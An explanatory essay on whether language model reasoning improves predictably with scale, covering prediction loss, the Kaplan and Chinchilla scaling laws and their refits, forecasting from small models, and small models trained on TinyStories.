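# Does reasoning ability improve smoothly and predictably as language models grow?

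## What is scaled, what is measured, and what the claim says

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Developers have improved these programs largely by scaling them, which means giving them more adjustable numbers, more text to learn from and more computation. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) compared models of very different sizes and concluded that performance, meaning skill at predicting text, improves "smoothly and predictably" with scale. Reasoning means reaching an answer by combining several pieces of information or steps rather than recalling it. A model can get better at predicting text without getting better at reasoning, so this finding does not establish whether reasoning improves in the same way.

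### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that has read "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. It answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles" and, once "Charles" has been added, to "Darwin".

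A model calculates these probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters gradually to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model's size is its number of parameters. The models that Kaplan and colleagues trained ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, mentions a recent open model, Inkling, with 975 billion parameters.

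Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. For each token, the model uses roughly two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. A model with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. Allen-Zhu estimates that such a run costs roughly $100,000. Because compute is about six times the product of parameters and tokens, choosing any two of these quantities approximately determines the third. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text, and developers use fitted loss formulas to choose the balance.

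### Loss and perplexity

Suppose a model has read "The" and the text continues "kettle is on the stove". The made-up probabilities below are those the model gave to each true next token before seeing it.

| True next token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| kettle | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| is | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| on | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| stove | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The loss is the average of the last column, here 1.98. A model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 7.2, so the model was on average about as unsure as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Averaging makes it possible to compare texts of different lengths, because the probability of a whole text shrinks as the text gets longer (for these five tokens it is already 0.00005).

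Jurafsky and Martin caution about comparing the perplexity of models that split text into tokens differently. If another model split "kettle" into two tokens but assigned the sentence the same probability, perplexity would be averaged over six tokens instead of five and would drop to 5.2, even though the model was no better at predicting the sentence.

The average also doesn't show where an improvement came from. The loss falls to 1.84 whether the probability of "kettle" rises from 0.01 to 0.02 or the probability of "stove" rises from 0.40 to 0.80. The first change might come from better estimates of which nouns are common, and the second from having learned where people put kettles.

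### Loss, test scores and reasoning

People use "performance" to mean loss, benchmark accuracy or reasoning. Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 25 percent, called the chance level.

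Jurafsky and Martin call the MMLU score a useful proxy for both a model's ability to reason and its factual knowledge, but the score doesn't separate the two. One MMLU question asks why governments discourage monopolies, which a student of economics could answer from memory. Another states that four daps equal seven yaps and five yaps equal three baps, and asks how many daps equal 42 baps. Answering it takes two successive conversions rather than recall. A model that gains ten points on MMLU may have gained them on either kind of question.

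A cleaner contrast needs two questions that differ only in whether answering requires connecting two facts. Suppose one sentence in a text states that Ines Moreau was born in 1962, and another states that Paul Adeyemi was born in the same year as Ines Moreau. "In what year was Ines Moreau born?" is a recall question, because one sentence contains both her name and the year. "In what year was Paul Adeyemi born?" is a two-hop question, because no sentence contains both Paul and 1962, so answering it requires going from Paul to Ines and then from Ines to 1962.

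Allen-Zhu built two tests on this pattern. The recall test gives five people's birth years and asks for one of them. The two-hop test is seven short sentences long. It gives three people's birth years, then three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and asks for the birth year of one of the three new people. The models had between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens of text. All of them answered at least 99 percent of the recall questions correctly when no other text intervened. On the two-hop questions, where guessing scores 33.3 percent, all stayed within five points of guessing except the 8-billion-parameter Transformers (the standard network design), which reached about 50 percent.

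These were base models, trained only by pretraining on text. The result does not show that language models in general cannot answer two-hop questions. Other researchers ask about facts that a model must have stored in its parameters, such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", the example in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*. On a set of questions about stored facts, answered without written intermediate steps, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports 60 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 9.7 percent for the older GPT-4. But models can fail a two-hop question even when they answer both of the single-fact questions inside it. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2023, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes it as persistent.

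### The chain from size to reasoning

The claim that reasoning improves predictably with size rests on a chain of four links:

1. More parameters, data and compute lower the loss.
2. A lower loss raises the probability that the model gives to correct answers.
3. Higher probabilities on correct answers raise test scores.
4. Higher test scores reflect better general reasoning.

Each link can be smooth or broken independently of the others, so evidence for one is not evidence for the next. A shortage of text could stop the loss from falling even if the relation between loss and scores still held. The loss could also keep falling for years while a particular skill did not change.

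The step from scale to loss has the best support. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, over many doublings. But this pattern is conditional, and returns diminish if developers increase only the model size or only the amount of text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model and not a universal theorem, because slopes can differ between experimental regimes.

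Loss does not directly track correct answers because it is averaged over all tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a two-hop inference among three candidates, and a model goes from guessing to certainty about the right answer on all such tokens. Its loss on each of them falls from 1.10 to 0, so its average loss falls by 0.0011. Doubling the parameters of a model with a loss of 2.5 would lower that loss by about 0.125, more than a hundred times as much. With these numbers, the loss curve would look almost the same whether or not the model mastered two-hop inference.

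In practice, loss and skill tend to move together. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues finding that loss corresponds to capability across models of different sizes and designs, as long as the training data stays the same. The correspondence can fail when the data changes. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined models that other researchers had trained on two different collections of text. One collection seemed to give better results on a question-answering test at a given loss when loss was measured on web pages, but the other seemed better when loss was measured on computer code.

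To forecast a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test, one has to forecast the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, point out that an answer counts as correct only if it beats the specific alternatives on offer. Suppose a smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and one wrong answer 0.08, while a larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. The probability of the right answer has doubled, but the score on the question has fallen from one to zero.

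Whether a higher score reflects better reasoning depends on the test. Most benchmarks are public and models train on web data, so a model that had the questions in its training data can score well from memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a wider "evaluation gap", in which results on existing tests do not reliably reflect how systems perform in real use. A scaling law for loss does not show whether higher scores reflect better reasoning.

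### Three meanings of "predictable"

A curve can be predictable in the sense that it is smooth, so models of similar size get similar results. This kind of predictability describes models that already exist.

A stronger sense of the claim is that the curve can be extrapolated from small models to predict the result for a large one. A smooth curve does not guarantee this. Accuracy on a hypothetical four-option test could follow a smooth S-shaped curve: 25.0 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP of training compute, 25.2 at 10²¹, 28.6 at 10²², 62.5 at 10²³ and 96.4 at 10²⁴. If the test has 500 questions, luck typically moves a score by about two points either way. Someone who had trained only the three smallest models could hardly tell this curve from a flat line, let alone predict where it turns upward. For this reason, Lourie and colleagues classify such S-shaped curves separately from predictable ones. S-shaped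 curves are one way that what researchers call an emergent ability can arise, meaning an ability that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

The most demanding version of the claim is that the regularity holds for each task, not only on average. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this difference to the one between daily weather and seasonal averages. If one task out of 46 jumps from 0 to 100 percent, the average rises by about two points, which would be hard to notice on a graph. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes averages that change smoothly while individual tasks improve with scale, level off or get worse (inverse scaling). When Lourie and colleagues sorted 46 tasks from an earlier study, they found smooth, predictable improvement in 18.

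The original claim by Kaplan and colleagues is about loss, not performance on each task, and it holds in the first two senses within the range they measured. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) says that scaling laws generally predict only the loss, and that it is largely impossible to predict when a specific skill will appear. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) is milder, and says that more compute brings smooth and predictable improvements in loss and, "to a lesser extent", in task performance.

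### Forecasting a large model from small ones

The distinction matters most to people who must make decisions before a large model exists. Schaeffer and colleagues list engineers who want to know what an expensive training run will return, and economists and governments who have to think about taxation, regulation and safety. Loss is of little direct use to economists and governments, since nobody knows how to convert it into jobs or harms. Ganguli and colleagues argue that predictable loss speeds up the development of large models by making investment in them less risky, while unpredictable skills make the consequences hard to anticipate. *How scaling changes model behavior*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, similarly contrasts confidence that the next model's loss will be lower with ignorance of how its behaviour will change.

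The usual way to predict a large model's performance is to train several small models, fit a curve to their results and extend it to the larger size. Allen-Zhu's results allow a rough test of this method. The small models are the plain Transformers with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters, and the target is the one with 8 billion, each trained on a trillion tokens. The perplexity forecast below comes from a power law (a straight line when both axes are logarithmic) through the two smaller models' losses. The test score forecasts come from a straight line through their scores plotted against the logarithm of model size.

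| Measure | 1.3 billion | 3 billion | Forecast for 8 billion | Measured at 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 13.67 | 11.45 | 9.4 | 9.60 |
| MMLU accuracy | 44.5% | 53.2% | 63% | 60.6% |
| Two-hop accuracy | near chance (33.3%) | near chance | near chance | about 50% |

Two points are too few for a good fit. Still, the forecasts are within about 2 percent for perplexity and within three points for MMLU, while the forecast for two-hop questions misses the first sign of the skill. Measuring the loss more carefully would not have helped, because the error comes from a later step, and a forecast about reasoning is only as accurate as its least accurate step. We also can't tell from the 50 percent figure what a still larger model would do. When Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the seven sentences, most of the gain disappeared.

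## How prediction loss falls with parameters, data and compute

To derive a scaling law for loss, researchers choose a formula with a few unknown constants and use a computer to find the values that best fit the final losses of small models. They then use the formula to predict the loss of a large model, and compare the prediction with the actual loss after training it.

In 2026, the Marin team registered a forecast of the final loss for the largest run in Delphi, a series of openly released models, before starting that run. The model had 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ FLOP to train. The team based its forecast on models that had each used at most about 1/300 of that compute. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast came within 0.2 percent of the final loss.

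Forecasts like this are based on two papers, one from 2020 and one from 2022. Developers no longer follow either paper's advice exactly, but researchers still start from the formulas in both.

### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues fitted separate power laws relating prediction loss to parameters, data and compute. Each law holds when the other factors are plentiful, and the compute law also assumes that developers split compute optimally between model size and training length.

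| What limits the model | Fitted loss | Range of the fit | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | a factor of about a million | loss 16% lower |
| Training tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | a factor of more than 100 | loss 20% lower |
| Compute (C, in FLOP) | (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050 | a factor of about 100 million | loss 11% lower |

Because the exponents are small, these laws predict that halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters or a million times as much compute. The shape of the network mattered much less than its scale. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent.

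None of the three formulas includes a minimum loss. Taken literally, they imply that the loss approaches zero as parameters, data and compute grow, which is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues knew this, and they found a point where their laws contradict each other. If developers followed their advice on model size, the amount of data would grow so slowly that, at around 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens, the compute law would give a lower loss than the data law allows. They suggested that the loss at that point, about 1.7, might be a rough estimate of how unpredictable text is. Their estimate of where the point lies could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

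They advised using additional compute mostly to train larger models. In their fits, the best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, so a hundred times more compute should go into a model about 29 times larger, trained on about 3.5 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd beside the table, where data has the larger exponent. The two results come from different fits. The data law describes models trained on a limited collection of text until they stop improving. The advice came from a fit of loss against the number of training steps, in which the penalty for stopping early shrinks quickly (its exponent is 0.76). Longer training therefore soon reduces the loss very little, and the best plan is to stop while the loss is still about 10 percent above where it would eventually settle.

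### Chinchilla

By 2022 the largest models had between 175 and 530 billion parameters, and most were trained on only about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) argued that these models were far too large for their compute budgets. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one analysis they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, which grew with compute, C, as C^0.49. Two other methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow about equally, each by a factor of about ten when compute grows a hundredfold.

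Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training a model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 7.16, compared with 7.75 for Gopher. Because some of the test text might have leaked into Chinchilla's larger training set, they put more weight on tests such as MMLU, where Chinchilla's accuracy was 67.6 percent and Gopher's was 60.0 percent.

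Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their advice and that of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually, and a model does best when the rate finishes falling just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues had used schedules of one length and read the losses for shorter training from the middle of long runs, where the rate was still high. Those losses were worse than properly scheduled short runs would have produced. The distortion was largest at small compute budgets, where it made short training look worse than it was and so favoured smaller models, which can train for longer on the same compute. The estimated best model size therefore started too low and grew too quickly as compute increased. Kaplan and colleagues had compared schedules, but they reported the result only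 for models trained to convergence, where this problem does not appear.

Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters. The best loss for a given compute curves slightly on log-log axes, so small models give a different slope from large ones.

### The formula and its constants

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted all their final losses with one formula, now usually known as the Chinchilla formula:

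L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. After "She bought a", the next word could be "coat" or "car", and even an ideal predictor could not always predict the right one. E is meant to be the average loss from such uncertainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, too few to reproduce the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens for a limited number of steps. The formula assumes that the model does not train on repeated text, so it may not hold if developers run short of text and have to reuse it.

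The published constants turned out to be faulty. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a graph and refitted the formula.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |
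| Standard error of the refit | 0.03 | 124.58 | 0.02 | 1293.23 | 0.02 |

The original fit had two faults. The program that searched for the constants stopped too early, as one of its users later confirmed. Hoffmann and colleagues also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. Their range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was suspiciously narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

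The correction supports the main advice, because the refit gives about 20 tokens per parameter and agrees with the other two methods. The original constants implied about 70, which didn't match how Chinchilla itself was trained. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) cites *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) for the view that the recommended ratio holds up fairly well despite these discrepancies.

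### What ten times the scale buys

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the refitted constants give a loss with a size term of 482.01 / (10⁹)^0.3478 = 0.357 and a data term of 2085.43 / (2 × 10¹⁰)^0.3658 = 0.356.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Irreducible loss | Size term | Data term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.817 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
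| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.817 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.817 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |

Each row uses a hundred times the compute of the row above. The first step lowers the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.18, and a third step, to a trillion parameters, would lower it by 0.08. The reducible loss (the size and data terms together) falls from 0.713 to 0.314 to 0.138. Each step leaves about 44 percent of it, and this constant proportion is what makes the relationship a power law. The irreducible loss stays the same, so its share of the total rises from 72 to 93 percent. Perplexity falls from 12.6 to 8.4 to 7.1, and no amount of scale would bring it below 6.2. These values apply only to the text and tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

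The size and data terms are almost equal in every row, which is roughly the condition for making the best use of compute. With a fixed compute budget, 1 percent more parameters means 1 percent fewer tokens, so the size term falls by α percent and the data term rises by β percent. Since α and β are close, these changes roughly cancel when the terms are about equal, and changing the split would gain little. For Gopher, the refitted formula gives a size term of 0.050 and a data term of 0.132, which implies that a smaller model trained on more text would have reached a lower loss with the same compute.

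### What developers fit now

Training on 20 tokens per parameter reaches a given loss with the least training compute, but each use of the model also takes compute, and a smaller model needs less. Marin therefore notes that a smaller model trained for longer may be preferable when people will use it heavily. For the same training compute, the smaller model's loss can be only slightly higher. Allen-Zhu trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, or 125 per parameter. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.076 for such a model, compared with 2.062 for a model with 20 billion parameters trained with the same compute at 20 tokens per parameter.

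Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) write in *Skaling* that frontier labs project their largest runs almost exclusively with a simpler law. The labs fix the ratio of tokens to parameters and fit the loss to compute alone, as a constant E plus a single power-law term. This law works for forecasting one recipe, but developers cannot use it to judge whether they chose a good ratio.

For that purpose researchers still need a formula with both N and D, and Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula is least accurate for models with unusually little or unusually much text for their size. Because it simply adds its terms, a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model reads a billion tokens or a trillion. In their measurements extra parameters helped more when there was more text. They restored this interaction, which Kaplan and colleagues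 had included in a combined formula of their own, by raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, the new formula reduces to the Chinchilla formula. On the researchers' own set of runs, it cut the average error for three much larger models from 5.2 to 0.7 percent. On a set from other researchers, it cut the error only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent, so it is too early to call the problem solved. An error of 2.3 percent is also larger than it sounds, because on a loss of 1.955 it is 0.045, a third of the reducible loss in the last row of the table.

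### How fragile the fits are

The irreducible loss, or floor, is hard to pin down because it is the value that the fitted curve approaches far beyond the largest model. Within the range of the data, a curve with a low floor and a gentle slope can look almost the same as one with a higher floor and a steeper slope. For 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the original Chinchilla constants (unrounded) and the refitted ones both give a loss of 2.53. At 100 billion parameters they give 1.90 and 1.96. At a trillion the original constants give 1.79, which is below the refit's floor of 1.82, though by less than that floor's standard error. The two fits also give quite different estimates of how much improvement is left. At 100 billion parameters, the reducible loss is 0.20 by the original fit and 0.14 by the refit.

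Very different curves can fit the same set of runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way to four published sets, including the Delphi runs and the points that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the alternatives differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much compute they predicted a given loss would take. Part of this spread arose because the usual method had missed the best possible fit by 2 to 180 percent. Better searching does not remove the problem, since on artificial data two curves within 1 percent of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75.

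These factors correspond to smaller differences in loss because the curve is so flat at large scale. Starting from the last row of the worked example, lowering the loss by another 0.05 would take about 12 times the compute. A forecast can therefore be close on loss and still be a poor guide to how much compute a target loss will require. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 just from the random starting point of training, which is enough to affect such compute estimates.

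Forecast accuracy also depends on the choice of formula. *Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts for Delphi's seven largest runs, which used up to 333 times the compute of any model in the fit. The Marin team's forecast was off by 0.018 on average, while a Chinchilla formula fitted to the smaller runs was off by 0.149, which is more than the reducible loss of the 100-billion-parameter model in the worked example.

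The way researchers count parameters can change the slope of the curve. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which encode the vocabulary, because the trend was cleaner without them. One of their small models, with 2 layers and a width of 128, had about 0.4 million parameters by their count, but its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would add 6.4 million. In a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288, the vocabulary adds only about 16 percent. Including it therefore moves small models much farther along the size axis than large ones. As *Small-Scale Experiments* recounts, Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 papers to choices like this, how long the learning rate takes to rise at the start of training, and whether researchers retune their settings for each model size.

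*Small-Scale Experiments* reports that tuning matters most. The researchers fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on a model with 268 million. Trying only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size produced no usable law, while 64 produced a rough one and 256 an accurate one. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared error of the forecast by 98 percent, whereas six different ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. This does not quite contradict Porian and colleagues, since laws that forecast loss well can still imply different ways of dividing a budget. The results do suggest that poor tuning explains some apparent failures of scaling laws at small sizes.

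Theory offers little help in deciding which fits to trust. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is still unclear why loss follows a power law. One proposal is that the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps, each from a separate skill.

### What the average covers

Despite these problems, the average loss on next-token prediction is predictable when researchers keep to one well-tuned recipe and one kind of training text. Delphi shows that this can hold over a factor of 300 in compute. The loss is also predictable on text unlike the training data. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and tested them on books and Wikipedia, where the loss was somewhat higher but fell in parallel with the loss on web pages.

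Averaging the loss over all kinds of text gives a clean trend but hides differences in how much each kind improves. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models to track the gaps between different kinds of text. Loss also depends on a token's position in a passage. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs, an older network design, did as well as Transformers on tokens near the beginning of a passage but worse on later tokens, where a model has more earlier text to draw on.

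## The smallest models that write coherent text

Kaplan and colleagues measured loss for models with as few as 768 parameters, but their loss curves don't show the size at which a model starts to write coherent text. In early 2023, the evidence suggested that this size was above 125 million parameters. GPT-2 small and GPT-Neo small, which are both about that size, could rarely stay coherent beyond a few words, even after long training on huge collections of web text.

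In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether English itself was too hard for small models or whether the training text covered too much. A model trained on Wikipedia has to learn a huge number of facts along with the grammar. Eldan and Li therefore built a collection of training text that kept grammar, plots and everyday common sense but left out most other things. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters trained on this text could write several paragraphs of fluent English, but only of one narrow kind.

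### Building and grading the stories

Eldan and Li started from a list of about 1,500 basic words, meant to match the vocabulary of a child of three or four. They had the large models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write the stories. Large models repeat themselves when given the same request many times, so each request included a random verb, noun and adjective from the list, plus random features such as a dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. Given the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" and told to use a bad ending, GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house until a thunderstorm brings the roof down.

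They then trained Transformers of many widths and depths on the stories, from about 1 million parameters to roughly 80 million by their count. Width, or hidden size, is how many values the model uses to represent each token, and depth, or the number of layers, is how many times in succession it updates those values. The models used only the 10,000 most common tokens, which kept the vocabulary from taking up most of the parameters.

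To grade the models, Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings, most of which break off mid-sentence, and had each model complete each opening ten times. They presented each completion to GPT-4 as a student's exercise and had it comment before giving marks out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. The table gives the average marks for models with 12 layers. The parameter counts are estimates (12 × layers × hidden size squared) and exclude the vocabulary embeddings.

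| Model | Parameters | Loss | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden size 64 | 0.6 million | 2.02 | 6.19 | 4.75 | 4.84 |
| Hidden size 128 | 2.4 million | 1.62 | 7.25 | 7.20 | 6.02 |
| Hidden size 256 | 9.4 million | 1.34 | 7.80 | 8.38 | 6.66 |
| Hidden size 512 | 38 million | 1.19 | 8.46 | 9.11 | 6.90 |
| Hidden size 768 | 85 million | 1.18 | 8.30 | 9.20 | 7.00 |
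| GPT-2 small | 85 million | | 5.40 | 4.32 | 3.70 |
| GPT-2 large | 708 million | | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | | | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

Even the narrowest of these models beat GPT-2 small on all three marks, with less than 1 percent of its parameters.

### Grammar first, creativity last

As models get wider, their grammar approaches GPT-4's level before their consistency and creativity do. The narrowest model in the table gets 71 percent of GPT-4's grammar score but only 48 percent of its consistency score. Consistency then rises fastest, reaching 92 percent at a hidden size of 512, compared with 97 percent for grammar. Creativity is still at 85 percent in the widest model shown. The same order appears within a single training run, where the grammar score stops improving before the other two.

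Eldan and Li write that consistency "emerges" when the hidden size goes from 64 to 128. Among models with 12 layers, the consistency score does rise most at that step, from 4.75 to 7.20. But the step also quadruples the number of parameters, and models with fewer layers have scores across much of the range between those two values.

| Consistency | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
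| Hidden size 64 | 2.41 | 3.77 | 4.45 | 4.75 |
| Hidden size 128 | 4.75 | 6.60 | 7.10 | 7.20 |
| Hidden size 256 | 7.20 | 7.76 | 8.02 | 8.38 |
| Hidden size 512 | 7.90 | 8.50 | 8.95 | 9.11 |
| Hidden size 768 | 8.42 | 9.01 | 9.34 | 9.20 |

A model with a hidden size of 128 and 2 layers gets the same consistency score as one with a hidden size of 64 and 12 layers, and their losses are close (1.92 and 2.02). Across all the models, consistency follows loss closely, whatever the mix of width and depth. The one steep rise is from 4.75 to 6.60, as loss falls from 1.92 to 1.78. Per unit of loss, that is about three times as fast as the rise at lower losses. The scores have no margins of error, so part of that steepness may be noise.

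The smaller models were already somewhat consistent, and consistency was improving with size, so the steep rise falls short of an emergent ability. Someone who had trained only the models with a hidden size of 64 could have guessed that consistency would keep rising, though probably not how quickly.

Depth and width affect a model differently. In a Transformer, a token can draw on earlier tokens only through a step called attention, which happens once per layer, so a single-layer model can do this only once. Eldan and Li tested the effect of depth on a second version of the corpus, in which instructions precede each story. Among models with a hidden size of 768, the score for following the instructions was 5.81 with one layer, 7.97 with two and 8.23 with twelve. Extra width doesn't make up for having only one layer. A model with 8 layers and a hidden size of 256 scored 7.92, with slightly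 fewer parameters than the one-layer model.

They also suggest that knowledge of facts depends more on width. The evidence is thin because it comes from nine prompts with one completion each. When a boy in a story asked what language people speak in France, a model with a hidden size of 256 answered French, while one twice as wide answered English.

### What kind of reasoning the stories show

In one prompt, Lily likes cats and dogs. She asks her mother for a dog, her mother says no, and the prompt ends with "so instead she asked". A sensible completion has to take the refusal into account, and the neatest is that Lily asks for a cat, since a dog has been ruled out.

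| Model | Completion |
|---|---|
| 1 million parameters, 8 layers | her mom |
| 2.5 million, 8 layers | her mom if she could have a dog |
| 8.3 million, 8 layers | her dad for a dog |
| 28 million, 8 layers | her dad for a cat |
| 33 million, 4 layers | her dad for a cat |
| 33 million, 2 layers | her dad for a dog (and her mother agrees) |
| 21 million, 1 layer | her mom again |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | her dad (and she gets a Chihuahua) |

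The completions improve with model size and depth, and the two in which the child chooses the cat come from models far smaller than GPT-2 XL. But a child might also reasonably ask the other parent for a dog, so it is hard to say exactly which completions fail.

Results on the other eight reasoning prompts are less consistent. In one, Jack promises Mary his apple if she gives him her banana, and she does. Only the four-layer model with 33 million parameters had Jack hand over the apple. In another, Jack's mother is out and his father is at home. The same four-layer model had Jack come home and greet his mother, while the model with 2.5 million parameters correctly chose his father. These results can't show how accuracy changes with size, because there are only nine prompts, each model gave one answer to each, and there is no chance level.

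Elimination is also hard to distinguish from familiarity with children's plots. Eldan and Li ruled out plain copying. They cut 100 training stories after about the first 40 percent and had the models finish them. The new endings shared little wording with the originals, and most of their four- or five-token sequences did not appear in the training data. But Eldan and Li concede that reuse of a more abstract pattern is almost impossible to measure. A model could have learned that a character who can't have one thing usually gets the other thing the story mentioned, and that pattern alone would produce the word "cat."

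Allen-Zhu's two-hop questions can't be answered by picking the most common continuation, because nothing in ordinary stories makes one birth year likelier than another. Models with 1.3 billion parameters scored close to chance on them. The small story models therefore probably had some local reasoning ability, tested in stories where the logical continuation is usually also the common one.

### A threshold for a model and a corpus together

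GPT-2 small has 12 layers and a hidden size of 768, the same as the last TinyStories model in the first table, but it scores 4.32 for consistency while the TinyStories model scores 9.20. Their vocabularies differ, but the main difference is their training data, so there is no single parameter count at which models begin to write coherent English.

This is partly because a small model trained on web text can lower its loss a great deal by learning spelling, names, common phrases and the conventions of different kinds of page, but very little by remembering which character has the hat. The children's stories have much less else to learn and are far more predictable. The loss of 1.18 is below the irreducible loss of 1.82 that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted for web text, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the tokens differ.

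The contest favoured the TinyStories models because the openings resembled their training text. *BERTtime Stories* (2024) reports that models trained on 100 million words or fewer of this text wrote stories about as good as those of models trained on the full set.

Restricting the vocabulary helps even when people wrote the text. Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, filtered a large web corpus using 21,036 words from transcripts of speech to children. They kept passages in which no more than 1.5 percent of the words fell outside the list. They then trained a model with 165 million parameters on the resulting 22 billion tokens, about half of them from books. On eight benchmarks filtered with the same words, the model averaged 64 percent, compared with 62 percent for Pythia 1B, a model about six times as large trained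 on ordinary text, and 45 percent for guessing. The smaller model averaged only 56 percent on the unfiltered benchmarks.

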